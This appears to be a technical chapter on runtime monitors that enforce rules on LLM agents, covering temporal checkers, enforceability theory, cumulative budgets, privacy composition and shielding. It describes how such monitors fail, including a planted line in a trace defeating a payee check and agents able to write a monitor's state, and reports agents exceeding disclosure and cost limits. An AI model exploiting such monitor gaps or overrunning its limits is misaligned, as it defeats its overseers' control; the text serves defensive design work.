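Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, introduced, applies rules about data while the agent is running. Its rule language has forms such as "Before", "After" and "Forall". Suppose a customer-service agent must identify a customer before it opens that customer's order. The corresponding "Before" rule says that any call to the order-details tool needs an earlier call to the tool that finds users by email, that the earlier call must have found somebody, and that the person it found must own the order. When the language model proposes opening an order, Agent-C goes through these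 steps:

1. It extracts the tool's name and arguments from the model's output.
2. It looks up any further facts the rule needs, such as who owns the order, using read-only functions that the tool's developers have supplied.
3. It translates the rule, the trace so far and the proposed call into a logical formula, and passes this to a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true.
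4. If the solver finds such values, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C discards the call and gets the model to generate another, up to a set number of attempts.

The formula can be made true exactly when some continuation of the lengthened trace obeys the rule. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, Agent-C tests whether the call would complete a bad prefix. An "After" rule might require the agent to close every file it opens. Opening a file passes the test, since the agent can still close it later.

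Kamath and colleagues proved that if the trace complies with the rules so far, it still complies after any call that Agent-C allows. Agent-C requires a positive answer from the solver, so it blocks the call when the search is inconclusive. This preserves the guarantee but also blocks some harmless actions. The guarantee also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data between the check and the call. Otherwise, the order's owner could change in that interval, just as the office flag could become outdated.

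Agent-C runs the solver on the trace at every call. ContrAgent, the system in Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo's *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), instead compiles each rule into a finite automaton before the agent starts. At each call, ContrAgent evaluates a fixed set of true-or-false tests, and the automaton changes state based only on the results. ContrAgent stores facts such as the caller's identity outside the automaton, and a test can check whether a field in the proposed call matches the stored value.

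Xiao and colleagues distinguish permanent violations from duties the agent has not yet carried out, and ContrAgent blocks a call only if the call would make a violation permanent. Some of its tests check a tool's result, such as whether the output contains a certain pattern. These tests cannot be evaluated until the tool returns, so a rule that depends on them can block later calls but not the one that produced the result.

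### Where the method breaks

An automaton can check a sequence incorrectly if the events it reads are mislabeled. Kekatos and colleagues labeled tool calls by searching for keywords in the tools' names. One of their keywords for an approval was "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also matches the name of the messaging service Slack. Calls to unrelated Slack tools therefore counted as approvals until they corrected the error.

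Because the check remembers earlier actions, one wrong label can affect many later decisions. If the check misses a Read, it lets every later Send through, and if it records a Read that didn't happen, it blocks every Send for the rest of the run. A rule that looked at each action alone would make one wrong decision for each wrong label.

Events may also be missing from the record. AgentDojo, a widely used collection of agent runs under attack, records no approvals. When Kekatos and colleagues applied their rules to it, the rule "no risky action without approval" flagged every risky action, just as a list of forbidden actions would have. A monitor that starts partway through a run has a similar problem, because "once Read" starts out false even if the agent has already read the file.

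Recorded history can also be false, because an agent's trace includes text that other people wrote. Kekatos and colleagues found that one planted line could defeat a simple check on where a payee came from in at least 94% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this by tying each payee to the lookup that produced it. The monitor's own variables need protection too. Schneider requires that the monitored program be unable to write to them, which rules out keeping the flag in an ordinary file if the agent can run shell commands.

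The number of states is a problem mainly for planning ahead. Thirty rules with two states each can be in over a billion combinations, but a monitor stores only the current one, in 30 bits. It can run a separate automaton for each rule and block any action that at least one of them rejects. Working out in advance whether an agent can finish its task without breaking any rules is harder, because the rules may interact. In the worst case, a planner has to examine every combination of rule states with every state of the environment.

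Other harms are never written as formulas. "Do not mislead the client" depends on the meaning of what the agent writes, and Kekatos and colleagues say their logic cannot express rules of this sort. A language model could label each message as misleading or not, and an automaton could then use the labels. The automaton would apply the rule exactly, but its verdicts would be no more reliable than the model's labels. If nobody has thought of a harm, the monitor has no rule against it, however much of the past it keeps.

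Even a rule that people can write down may not do what they intended. Kamath and colleagues warn that combining "Before" rules can forbid too much. Suppose a shop wants its agent to identify the customer and then look up the order before giving a refund. It might require a lookup before any refund, and identification before any lookup. The second rule applies to every lookup, so the agent can't look up an order for a warehouse worker who has no customer to identify.

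## Harms of omission and the limits of blocking actions

A monitor that works by blocking actions can enforce the office rule perfectly if it has a complete and accurate record of the run and the rule expresses exactly what its author meant. But it has nothing to block when the harm comes from something the agent did not do. For example, the office agent might give a contractor access to a folder and never revoke it, or discover that a customer's data has leaked and never warn the customer.

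### What stopping a run can enforce

Schneider asked which policies a mechanism can enforce if all it can do is stop the program. Firewalls and most of the protections in operating systems work like this. By definition, these mechanisms have no information about what the program will do later or could have done instead. Schneider's argument puts three conditions on any policy they enforce:

1. The mechanism sees only one run, so the policy must judge each run alone. It is therefore a trace property.
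2. The mechanism must judge from the prefix. If a prefix would be unacceptable as a complete run, the mechanism can't let it through in the hope that later steps will repair it, because the program might stop there. So if the policy rejects a prefix, it must also reject every extension of that prefix.
3. The mechanism must reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

If a run violates the policy, the mechanism must reject it after some finite prefix. It can't rely on later actions to repair that prefix, so no continuation of the prefix is acceptable. A safety property is a policy for which every violating run has such a prefix, so mechanisms that can only stop a run enforce only safety properties. This is true even if the mechanism remembers the whole run, so more memory doesn't help.

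The duty to revoke the contractor's access is not a safety property, because the agent could still Revoke after any prefix, just as it could still file a late report. The monitor's record can show that a revocation is due, but not that the agent has failed to make it. Stopping the agent would not help, because it could then never revoke the access.

Schneider's electronic-commerce example has the same gap. An automaton can require that once a customer has paid, the seller does nothing except serve that customer. But the seller can obey this rule by keeping the money and doing nothing. A guarantee of service after payment is not a safety property, so the automaton can't enforce it.

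### Deadlines and the clock

As with the hospital alarm, a deadline for revoking access, such as 24 hours after the agent grants it, turns the duty to revoke into a safety property. But somebody has to choose the deadline, and revoking access a minute late then breaks the rule just as never revoking it does.

Even with a deadline, a monitor may be unable to enforce the duty. It can stop the agent, but it cannot stop time from passing, which is what breaks the 24-hour rule. Schneider used a maximum waiting time in seconds to show that these mechanisms cannot enforce some safety properties. If the limit is instead a number of execution steps, the mechanism can enforce it by stopping the program before it exceeds the limit. Stopping the office agent this way would satisfy a step-based rule but leave the contractor with access.

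Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), built this difference into the theory. They divided events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and ones it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compared two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three ticks.
- After a request, a delivery must follow within three ticks.

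Both rules are safety properties, but the monitor can enforce only the login rule. After a failure, it counts the ticks and blocks logins until enough have passed. Under the delivery rule, a request followed by three ticks is still acceptable, so the monitor must allow it. The fourth tick breaks the rule, but the monitor can't block a tick. It could block every request from the start, but that would also block requests that the system would have met on time.

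Basin and colleagues proved that a monitor can enforce a trace property, without stopping any acceptable run, exactly when three conditions hold:

- Every violating trace, including one that ends at the moment of violation, has a bad prefix whose last action is controllable.
- A program can decide whether any given finite trace is the start of an allowed one.
- Doing nothing at all is allowed.

Failures, like clocks, can make a rule impossible to enforce. In another of their examples, a system that suffers a failure must undo its earlier actions in reverse order before it continues. A second failure halfway through the undoing breaks the rule. A monitor can enforce this rule if it can block failures, but not if it can only observe them.

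The same event may be controllable for one monitor and not for another. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which applies these ideas to European data-protection law, points out that controllability depends on what the system can do and how its designers connect it to the monitor.

This suggests a better fix for the contractor's access. Instead of requiring the agent to Revoke by Friday evening, the office can set the folder to deny the contractor access after that time. Like the login rule, this rule forbids a controllable action after a certain number of ticks. It works because the contractor can do harm only by opening the folder. No such rule can replace the missing warning, because the customer is harmed by not knowing about the leak, and blocking a later action would not inform them.

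### Refusing to let the agent finish

Another fix is to tie the duty to revoke access to the action that ends the task. "Never Finish while the contractor has access" is a safety property, because any violation happens when the agent Finishes. For one contractor, the monitor needs to remember only one bit, which turns on when the agent grants access and off when it Revokes.

This stops the agent from declaring the job complete while the folder is still open to the contractor, but it doesn't make it Revoke. If the agent does Other work forever, crashes or runs out of computing budget, it will never propose Finish, and the contractor will keep access.

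A programmer can go further by building the duty into the program's exits. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, describe a system in which every program has extra instructions that close all open resources wherever it can exit. A monitor can then let a program open a resource, even though stopping there would violate the policy, because the program will close the resource before it exits. This enforces more than a safety property without contradicting Schneider's result, because the monitor has information about the program's future that Schneider's mechanisms lack. The guarantee holds only if the program reaches one of those exits, which a power cut may prevent.

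### Holding actions back until the duty is done

Ligatti and colleagues also studied monitors that can change a run as well as stop it. An edit automaton can suppress a proposed action, insert one of its own, or delay an action by suppressing it and inserting it later. The researchers required that the actions that take effect always obey the policy, and that a run which already obeys it keeps its meaning.

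Their main example is a market where an agent must pay for any apples it takes, in either order. Taking apples without paying breaks the rule, but a later payment repairs the violation, so the rule is not a safety property. The edit automaton holds back each half of a purchase until the other half arrives:

| The agent proposes | Held back afterwards | What takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Take 3 apples | Take 3 | Nothing |
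| Pay for 3 apples | Nothing | Take 3, Pay for 3 |
| Pay for 2 apples | Pay for 2 | Nothing |
| Browse | Pay for 2 | Browse |
| Take 2 apples | Nothing | Take 2, Pay for 2 |

If the agent takes apples and then does anything other than pay for them, the automaton issues a warning and cancels the purchase.

The monitor must be able to both suppress and insert actions. If it could only suppress actions, it couldn't restore a Take when the payment arrived. If it could only insert actions, it would have to respond to a Pay by letting it through, stopping the agent or adding a Take. Letting it through fails if no Take follows, and the other two responses may spoil a purchase that the agent was about to complete.

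The general method is to hold back every action until the run so far is acceptable, then release the held actions. Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce any requirement on finite runs this way, provided that a program can check the requirement and that doing nothing satisfies it. If the monitor cannot delay actions, and must let each action of an acceptable run through before it considers the next, even edit automata can enforce only safety properties when the agent could propose any sequence.

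Runs that never end are harder to handle. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that holding actions back works for "infinite renewal" properties, under the same two provisos. Under such a property, an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are, so during an acceptable run the monitor can repeatedly release the actions it has held.

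"An agent that does anything must eventually perform an audit" is a renewal property, because every prefix after the audit is acceptable. "Every resource that the agent opens must eventually be closed" is not a renewal property if there is more than one resource. For example, an agent could open resource 1, open 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4, close 3 and so on. It eventually closes every resource, but at least one is always open. A monitor that held back the agent's actions until all resources were closed would never let any action through. An agent managing access for contractors whose contracts overlap could produce such a run.

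Enforcing the audit rule doesn't guarantee an audit. If the agent never performs one, the monitor never releases any of the agent's actions, so the agent achieves nothing. That may be acceptable when the duty arises from the agent's own actions, as the duty to pay arises from taking apples. But blocking actions doesn't help with the leaked data, because the customer needs the warning even if the agent does nothing else.

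The general method can also hold back far more than its designers intended. Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, compared the hand-drawn market automaton with the one that the proof constructs. They gave both a run in which the agent takes one apple without paying, browses, and then pays for two apples and takes them. The hand-drawn automaton issues a warning about the single apple and completes the later purchase. The constructed one outputs nothing, because it releases only the longest acceptable prefix and the unpaid apple makes every prefix that includes it unacceptable. Both meet the formal definition of enforcement, which specifies little about how to handle a bad run.

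### When an action cannot wait

A monitor can delay an action only if nothing that happens in the meantime depends on that action. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and waits for the reply. The monitor can't hold the email until it sees how the program uses the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. A monitor also can't safely delay an action whose effect depends on when it happens.

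The problem is worse for language-model agents, because if the monitor holds back a Read, the agent doesn't get the text it needs to choose its next step. Ligatti and Reddy (2010) point out that the edit-automaton model leaves out the results of actions, so it can't represent even a program that reads an input and prints it. They call arbitrary postponement "normally unrealistic".

Sometimes a monitor can show an agent the results of its actions before they take effect outside. For example, a coding agent can edit and test a private copy of a program while the monitor holds the changes back to publish them together. Databases handle transactions similarly. This doesn't work for an email to an outsider, because the agent can't see the response until the email has been sent.

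A monitor may also be unable to delay some events. *Optimal Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events* deals with monitors that can delay controllable events but must pass uncontrollable ones on immediately. An uncontrollable event can then overtake a delayed action that came before it, so the monitor can guarantee to preserve the order of the controllable events but not of the whole run.

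Ligatti and Reddy proposed a more realistic model in which the monitor must respond to each action or result before it receives the next. The monitor can still take actions of its own before it returns a result. When a program asks to shut down the computer, for example, the monitor can first ask the user to confirm. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) found that such monitors can enforce every safety policy and some others, including some liveness policies. If the office agent proposes Finish while the contractor still has access, a monitor of this kind could Revoke first and then let the agent Finish.

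### Having the monitor perform the duty

That doesn't cover an agent that never proposes Finish. A monitor can handle this case if it can act without waiting for the agent. In *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024), Hublet, Lima and colleagues describe a monitor that can issue commands just before each tick of the clock. They sort events into those the monitor can cause, those it can suppress and those it can only observe.

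In one example, a company must delete a user's data within 30 days of a request. The monitor can only observe the request and can't stop the deadline from passing, but it can cause the deletion. If the company's system hasn't deleted the data by the last moment before the deadline, the monitor orders the deletion itself.

This works only if the time between ticks exceeds the total time needed for the system to report events and carry out commands, for messages to travel both ways, and for the monitor to decide. The duty also needs a finite deadline, because otherwise there is no last moment when the monitor must act. Hublet and colleagues built a tool, WhyEnf, that enforced all the data-protection policies in their case study in real time. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025) extends the approach to rules that involve calculations, such as totals over many events.

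Tools for AI agents don't always support such duties directly. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which checks agents' proposed actions against rules about their history. Its rule language has no built-in notion of time, so people writing rules with deadlines have to handle the timestamps by hand. The paper lists better support for time-limited duties as a future extension. Timestamps also wouldn't be enough for a monitor that runs only when the agent proposes an action, because a deadline can pass while the agent is idle.

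A monitor that performs duties needs the authority to do so, and Ligatti and colleagues note that it may lack the secret keys that some actions require. It also needs exact instructions. A simple program can carry out fixed operations, such as revoking access, deleting a record or sending every customer a standard warning about a leak, but working out which customers are affected and what they should do takes judgment. If the office gives that job to a second language model, it also has to check what that model sends.

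## Harms that add up

Harms that build up over many actions are easier to prevent than harms from a missing action. A monitor can block the action that would push the total too far, but only if it keeps a running total. It can do little about a missing action unless it can act itself.

### A budget for payments

Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers up to 1,000 at a time and up to 2,500 in a week. The agent pays 900 on each of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. An approver that checks only the size of each payment approves all three, although they total 2,700 and exceed the weekly limit.

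In general, give every action a a cost c(a) of zero or more, such as the amount paid, and require that the running sum never exceed a limit B. This is a safety property, because the sum passes B at a definite step and nothing later can bring it back down. The monitor needs one number, the remaining budget b:

```
start:   b = B
test:    allow a only if c(a) <= b
update:  if a runs, b = b - c(a)
```

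In the example, b starts at 2,500 and falls to 1,600 and then 700 after two payments of 900. The monitor blocks a third payment of 900 but would allow one of 700. If all amounts are whole numbers, b has 2,501 possible values, so the monitor can store it in 12 bits.

A limit on each payment cannot replace a weekly budget. If the agent can make any number of payments, it can exceed any total with small ones. If it makes at most ten payments a week, a limit of 250 on each would keep the total to 2,500. But that limit would also block a payment of 900 in a week when the agent makes no other payments.

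The monitor has to subtract each cost when it approves the payment, not when the money leaves the account. Otherwise, the flag may be out of date when the monitor considers the next payment.

Costs must also never be negative. If a supplier's refund counts as a negative cost, the sum can rise above 2,500 on Tuesday and be back below it by Friday, so a limit on the week's final total differs from a limit that applies at every step. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), a paper on training agents to stay within such budgets, uses non-negative costs because they make the two limits the same.

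### Averages, windows and discounts

A limit of 2,500 can also apply to the average over many runs. Researchers who train agents usually state limits this way, using a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version also assigns a cost to each step, and the goal is to find the policy, or way of choosing actions, that does best at the task while keeping the expected total cost within a limit.

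An agent can meet an average spending limit of 2,500 a week by spending nothing in half the weeks and 5,000, twice the limit, in the other half. Trained agents behave somewhat like this. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained a simulated car to reach goals at an average cost of at most 25 per run. Its cost averaged 24.4 across all runs but exceeded 25 in 36.4% of them, and those runs averaged 46.

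A limit on the average across runs is not a trace property, because no single run can violate it. A monitor that reads one run at a time can still enforce the limit by keeping every run below it, but this is stricter than the requirement.

Another choice is when the budget resets. If it resets every Monday, the agent can pay 2,500 on Sunday and 2,500 the next day. A moving window prevents this by limiting the total over any seven consecutive days, but the monitor then has to store a separate total for each of the last seven days. For example, suppose the agent's only recent payment was 2,000. It may pay another 500 today, whether it made that payment yesterday or six days ago. If it pays nothing today, then tomorrow it may pay 2,500 if the earlier payment was made six days ago, but only 500 if it was made yesterday.

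A window limits the rate of spending but not the total. At 2,500 a week, the agent can spend 130,000 in a year. That may be fine for payments out of a regular income, but not for disclosures of private facts, which people cannot take back when the limit resets.

Reinforcement learning researchers also often discount costs, which means multiplying a cost that comes t steps into the run by γᵗ, for some γ below 1. This keeps the sum finite even if the run never ends. But suppose an agent does 1 unit of harm at every step and γ is 0.9. After n steps the discounted total is

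1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ = 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ),

which is always less than 10. The agent never breaks a discounted limit of 10, although the real total is 100 after 100 steps and grows without bound. A single harm of 1,000 units that comes 100 steps into the run adds less than 0.03 to the discounted total.

To track a discounted limit on harm, Sootla and colleagues subtract the harm done at each step from the remaining budget, then divide the result by the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9, an agent that starts with a budget of 10 and does 1 unit of harm has (10 − 1)/0.9 = 10 left, so it can do the same amount of harm at every step without ever reducing its budget. In their own experiments, they set γ to 1 for harm, so it was not discounted. Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared discounted and undiscounted budgets, and the discounted one did substantially worse. They suggest that this is partly because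 the benchmark's limits apply to undiscounted harm, and partly because repeated division inflates early harm and gives the agent a wider range of budgets to learn about.

### Which limits show a violation in time

The definitions of safety and liveness given earlier sort traces into allowed and forbidden. In *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023) extended them to properties that give each infinite trace a value, such as a total cost or a response time. They imagine a "ghost monitor" that watches a trace and tracks every value the whole trace could still have. It can reject a claim about the value once no continuation would make the claim true.

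Henzinger and colleagues call a property safe if the ghost monitor can reject every false claim of the form "the value is at least v" after finitely many steps, and co-safe if the same holds for "the value is at most v". When the value measures harm, a monitor needs co-safety, because it can then detect any breach of an upper limit at a definite step. They proved that a property is co-safe exactly when its value is the highest of a series of values assigned to the prefixes (or the limit they approach, if there is no highest). A running total of non-negative harms fits this description, as does the longest time that anyone has waited for a response.

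The average response time over an infinite run, however, could still take any value after any finite number of steps, so the ghost monitor can never reject any claim about it. A limit on long-run average spending has the same weakness. An agent that pays out a million on its first day and nothing afterwards has a long-run average of zero per day. A company that wants to limit a rate therefore needs a window of fixed length, so that each violation occurs on a particular day.

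*Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) shows that discounted totals are both safe and co-safe. If each step adds at most 1 unit of harm before discounting and the discount factor γ is 0.9, everything after step n adds at most 10 × 0.9ⁿ. After 44 steps this is less than 0.1, so a monitor could stop there and still give the final total to within 0.1. This makes discounted totals easy to monitor, but a bad measure of harm for agents that run for thousands of steps, because almost nothing the agent does after the first few dozen steps affects the total.

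### Training an agent to watch its budget

A payment monitor can simply refuse a payment. A robot that is already rolling toward a hazard is harder to stop, so it has to learn to leave itself some room. The method of Sootla and colleagues trains an agent to do this by making the remaining budget part of its state, a technique called state augmentation. It changes the training environment in two ways:

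1. At every step, the agent observes its remaining budget along with everything else, and the environment updates the budget after each action.
2. Once the budget falls below zero, the environment replaces the normal task cost with a large fixed penalty at every step.

Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the agent, because the limit is now part of an ordinary Markov decision process. Sootla and colleagues proved that if the penalty is infinite, an optimal policy with a finite expected cost stays within the budget with probability one. In practice, training needs a finite penalty and finds only an approximately optimal policy, so the guarantee does not hold exactly.

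The tests used simulated machines, with each agent trained five times and each trained version evaluated on 100 runs. In one task, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright with a safety budget of 30, which it used up whenever the pendulum was within a certain range of angles. Three standard algorithms stayed within the budget in every run once they had the augmented state and the penalty. Methods that limit only average budget use exceeded it in some runs. In a harder task, in which a robot drives to a goal around an unsafe area, the new method went over budget in a few runs, while the methods based on averages did so regularly. The new method had a worse average task score, because in a few runs the agent seemed to put safety ahead of reaching the goal.

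Sootla and colleagues also removed the budget from the state but kept the penalty. On a double pendulum, the agent could no longer observe how much budget it had left, so it used less than it was allowed and did much worse at the task. On the single pendulum, the change made little difference, because the test runs all started from nearly the same position and had used similar amounts of budget by any given step.

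An agent can exceed its budget even when it can see how much remains. The simulated car that exceeded its limit in 36.4% of runs could see its remaining budget throughout, but its training limited only the average cost. When Moghimi and Ávila Pires instead penalized the amount by which each run went over, the car exceeded the limit in 9.4% of runs and scored almost as well (33.3, compared with 34.0). Both cars were trained on many different budgets. A car trained with the per-run penalty on a budget of 25 alone exceeded it in 0.7% of runs and scored 30.1.

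Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training does not prevent violations while the agent is still learning. An agent also has to avoid situations where it has some budget left but too little to finish safely, so *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) defines the safe actions separately for each combination of state and remaining budget.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to text. The system gives each response a harm budget of 10. A separate model scores the harm of each partial response, and the system searches for continuations that keep the total within the budget. It kept 100% of responses within budget for Beaver-7B-v3, a model already trained for safety, and 91.04% for Alpaca-7B, which was not. Ji and colleagues also proved that an optimal policy would stay within budget with probability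 1, but the practical search fell short of that for about 9% of Alpaca's responses. The experiment dealt with single responses, so it didn't test whether a budget holds over a long series of an agent's actions.

### Small risks over many steps

Costs are not always certain. An action may have only a small chance of doing serious harm, and an approver that looks at one action at a time may reasonably accept a risk of 0.1%. If an agent takes 1,000 such actions and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm is

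1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The figure depends heavily on whether the risks are independent. Suppose one installation in 1,000 has a faulty tool that does harm every time the agent uses it. The chance of harm is then 0.1% whether the agent uses the tool once or 1,000 times, because either every use does harm or none does. At the other extreme, if each of 1,000 actions has a 0.1% chance of doing harm but no two can both do harm, the chances add up to 100%.

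The chance of at least one harm is never more than the sum of the chances of each harm, even when the harms are not independent. An approver can therefore keep the risk of a whole run at or below 1% by adding up the estimated risks of the actions it approves and refusing any action that would bring the total above 1%. This limit is guaranteed if each estimate is at least as high as the action's true risk, given everything that has happened so far in the run.

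That condition is hard to check. If a 1% limit on total risk is spread evenly over 1,000 steps, each step can carry a risk of only 0.001%. Showing with 95% confidence, from testing alone, that a type of action does harm no more often than that would take about 300,000 independent trials without a single harm. A language model's rating of "very low risk" is far less precise than this.

### Privacy as a budget

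Differential privacy is a case where mathematicians can say exactly how much each action costs and how the costs add up. Suppose an analyst asks questions about a database of medical records and the system adds random noise to every answer. Let D and D′ be two versions of the database that differ in one person's record. The answering method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

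Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ is zero, ε alone bounds the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, so the analyst learns very little about anyone from a single answer.

If the analyst asks 100 such questions, these factors multiply, so the values of ε add up. This rule, called basic composition, gives a total of 100 × 0.1 = 10. The combined factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is almost no protection. An approver that checked only whether each question had an ε of 0.1 or less would approve all 100 questions, or any larger number of them.

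Basic composition assumes that every answer reveals as much as it possibly could. With random noise, some answers point toward the truth about a person and others point away from it, so they partly cancel out. A better bound, which *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2018) credits to Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, takes advantage of this. For k questions, each with the same ε and a δ of zero, the total is

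ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

where δ′ is a small extra δ that the whole series has to accept. With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 0.00001, the first term is about 4.80 and the second about 1.05, for a total of 5.85. The combined factor falls from about 22,000 to about 350.

This result is called advanced composition. For small ε, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions. Smith (2025) explains in the course notes *Lecture 10* that the improvement requires a nonzero δ, since kε is the best provable total without one. Advanced composition also doesn't help with a short series. For ten questions at the same settings, it gives about 1.62, while basic composition gives 1. The advanced bound is smaller only from the 29th question on. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, later worked out exactly how much privacy a series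 of questions can lose in the worst case, and described methods of answering that lose that much.

*Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares the total to a sum of money that a designer divides among the parts of a system. Giving one part a larger share makes its answers more accurate but leaves less for the rest. But an analyst may not know in advance how accurate each answer needs to be, and may look at the first ten answers before deciding how much to give the eleventh.

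*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced two tools for this situation. A privacy filter has a fixed budget and stops the analysis before the analyst exceeds it. A privacy odometer has no budget and reports how much privacy the analyst has used so far. Under basic composition, a filter is the payment monitor with ε in place of money, and *DDUO* (2021) notes that choosing each ε along the way does not increase the total. Advanced composition needs more care because it relies on chance variations canceling out, and an analyst who has seen the earlier answers can choose when to stop or use more privacy. Filters still achieve the same totals as for a series fixed in advance, except for slightly worse constants. The totals for odometers can be slightly worse than those for filters.

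### When harms interact

Adding up a separate harm score for each action can give the wrong total if the harm of one action depends on others. Suppose an agent answers questions about an anonymous patient. The patient's town, date of birth and occupation may each fit thousands of people, while all three together fit only one. If each fact is scored by how much it reveals by itself, the sum may be far below the real harm. The sum can also be too high, as when an agent sends somebody the same document twice and the score doubles, although the second copy reveals nothing new.

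One way to correct this is to let the cost of an action depend on the history. Write H(h) for the total harm done by a history h, with H = 0 at the start, and charge each action for the harm it adds:

c(a | h) = H(ha) − H(h).

When we add up these costs over a run, the intermediate values of H cancel and leave the harm of the whole run. The monitor can then use the same test as before, but it can no longer work out the next cost from one number alone. It also has to store which facts the agent has revealed, which takes one bit per fact.

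Defining H is harder, because somebody has to say how harmful every combination of facts would be. Even 20 facts have more than a million combinations. The office could instead count each fact as adding the most harm it could add to any combination. The total would then never be too low, but the agent would run out of budget much sooner than necessary.

Differential privacy avoids this problem because its guarantee for each answer holds regardless of what the analyst already knows, including all the earlier answers. Few other harms can be limited by a similar guarantee. For example, nobody has a formula for how much a series of slightly misleading emails will damage a client's trust.

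### A test with a calendar agent

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested whether a real agent would exceed a cumulative limit when every one of its actions was acceptable. Most of the paper concerns violations that show only when one compares runs, but this experiment is about a total within a single run. They gave a language model, Qwen3-30B, a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited amount of disclosure overall. Each action passed its own permission check. The agent did the task 60 times under each of three conditions:

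| Guard | How it decides | Runs over the consent limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Applies no check beyond the permission for each action | 22 of 60 |
| Intent check | Compares each action with the declared purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Cumulative guard | Adds up what the agent has disclosed and denies actions once the total exceeds the limit | 0 of 60 |

The intent check made no measurable difference. A disclosure can fit the task's purpose and still bring the total disclosed above a safe amount, which cannot be seen from that action alone. However, with 60 runs per condition, the experiment could not rule out a modest benefit; the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 percentage points worse than no guard to 20 points better.

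The result for the cumulative guard is not very surprising, because the guard tracks the same total that defines a failure. Pandey and colleagues treat it as confirmation that the guard works as designed. It was less certain that the guard would leave harmless work alone, so they ran two controls, a harmless version of the task and a version with a clean statement of intent, 60 times each. The agent never exceeded the limit in either control, even without a guard, and the cumulative guard blocked none of those runs. From 60 runs without a false alarm, they calculate that the true rate of false alarms in each control is probably below 4.9%.

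They repeated the three conditions with a second model, Gemma-4, which never exceeded the limit, with or without a guard. The permission checks would have let either model exceed the limit, but only Qwen3-30B did.

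## Points of no return and the winning-region test

By the time a violation is about to happen, blocking an action may no longer prevent it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading toward a cliff. The car has to slow down well before the edge, before anything has gone wrong. If it doesn't, it will reach a point where it is too close and moving too fast for the monitor to stop it in time.

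A doomed prefix contains no violation yet, but the agent can no longer guarantee avoiding one. It differs from a bad prefix because the agent may still avoid a violation by luck. To keep a run safe without relying on luck, a monitor has to block the action that would make the prefix doomed, which may come long before any violation.

### A record with up to three copies

Suppose an agent looks after a record that can have up to three copies, and at least one copy must always exist. On each turn the agent can Copy (add a copy if there are fewer than three), Wait (change nothing), or Delete (remove a copy). After each action, at most one copy can fail.

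If the agent Deletes when there are two copies, one is left. This doesn't break the rule, so a monitor that checks only for violations would allow it. But the last copy may fail before the agent's next turn, and the monitor can't block a disk failure.

We can treat this as a game between the agent and an environment that always does its worst, and find the losing positions by working backwards from zero copies:

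1. With zero copies, the agent has lost.
2. With one copy and the environment to move, the agent has also lost, because that copy can fail.
3. With one copy and the agent to move, Wait and Delete both lose. But Copy makes two copies, and only one can fail, so this position is not lost.
4. With two or three copies and the environment to move, at least one copy survives until the agent's turn. Step 3 showed that the agent can continue from there, so there are no more losing positions.

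The table gives the number of copies the agent will have at its next turn if one fails:

| Copies now | After Copy | After Wait | After Delete | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Any |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Copy or Wait |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Copy |

An agent that takes only permitted actions never loses the record, but it sometimes keeps a copy it could have deleted safely, since in many runs no copy would have failed. Basin and colleagues' theorem implies that some unnecessary caution of this kind is unavoidable, because the monitor can't block the disk failure that completes the violation.

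Refusing actions is also not enough when only one copy is left. If the agent proposes Wait and the monitor refuses, the turn still passes and the last copy may fail. The monitor has to either make the agent choose Copy or do the copying itself.

The result depends heavily on what the environment can do. Suppose two copies can fail on each turn. With one copy, the agent loses because both copies can fail after a Copy. With two, it can make a third, but two failures bring it back to one. With three, it can at best keep all three, and two failures again leave it with one. The agent therefore loses from every position. Allowing more copies would only delay the loss, since the agent adds one per turn while the environment can remove two.

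### The general method

The same calculation works for any safety property and any environment with finitely many states. Each position combines a state of the environment with a state of the rule's automaton, as in the product described earlier, and records whose turn it is. The algorithm is:

```
Lost = all positions where the rule is already broken
repeat
    add every environment position with some move into Lost
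    add every agent position where all actions lead into Lost
until there is nothing to add
Winning region = all positions not in Lost
```

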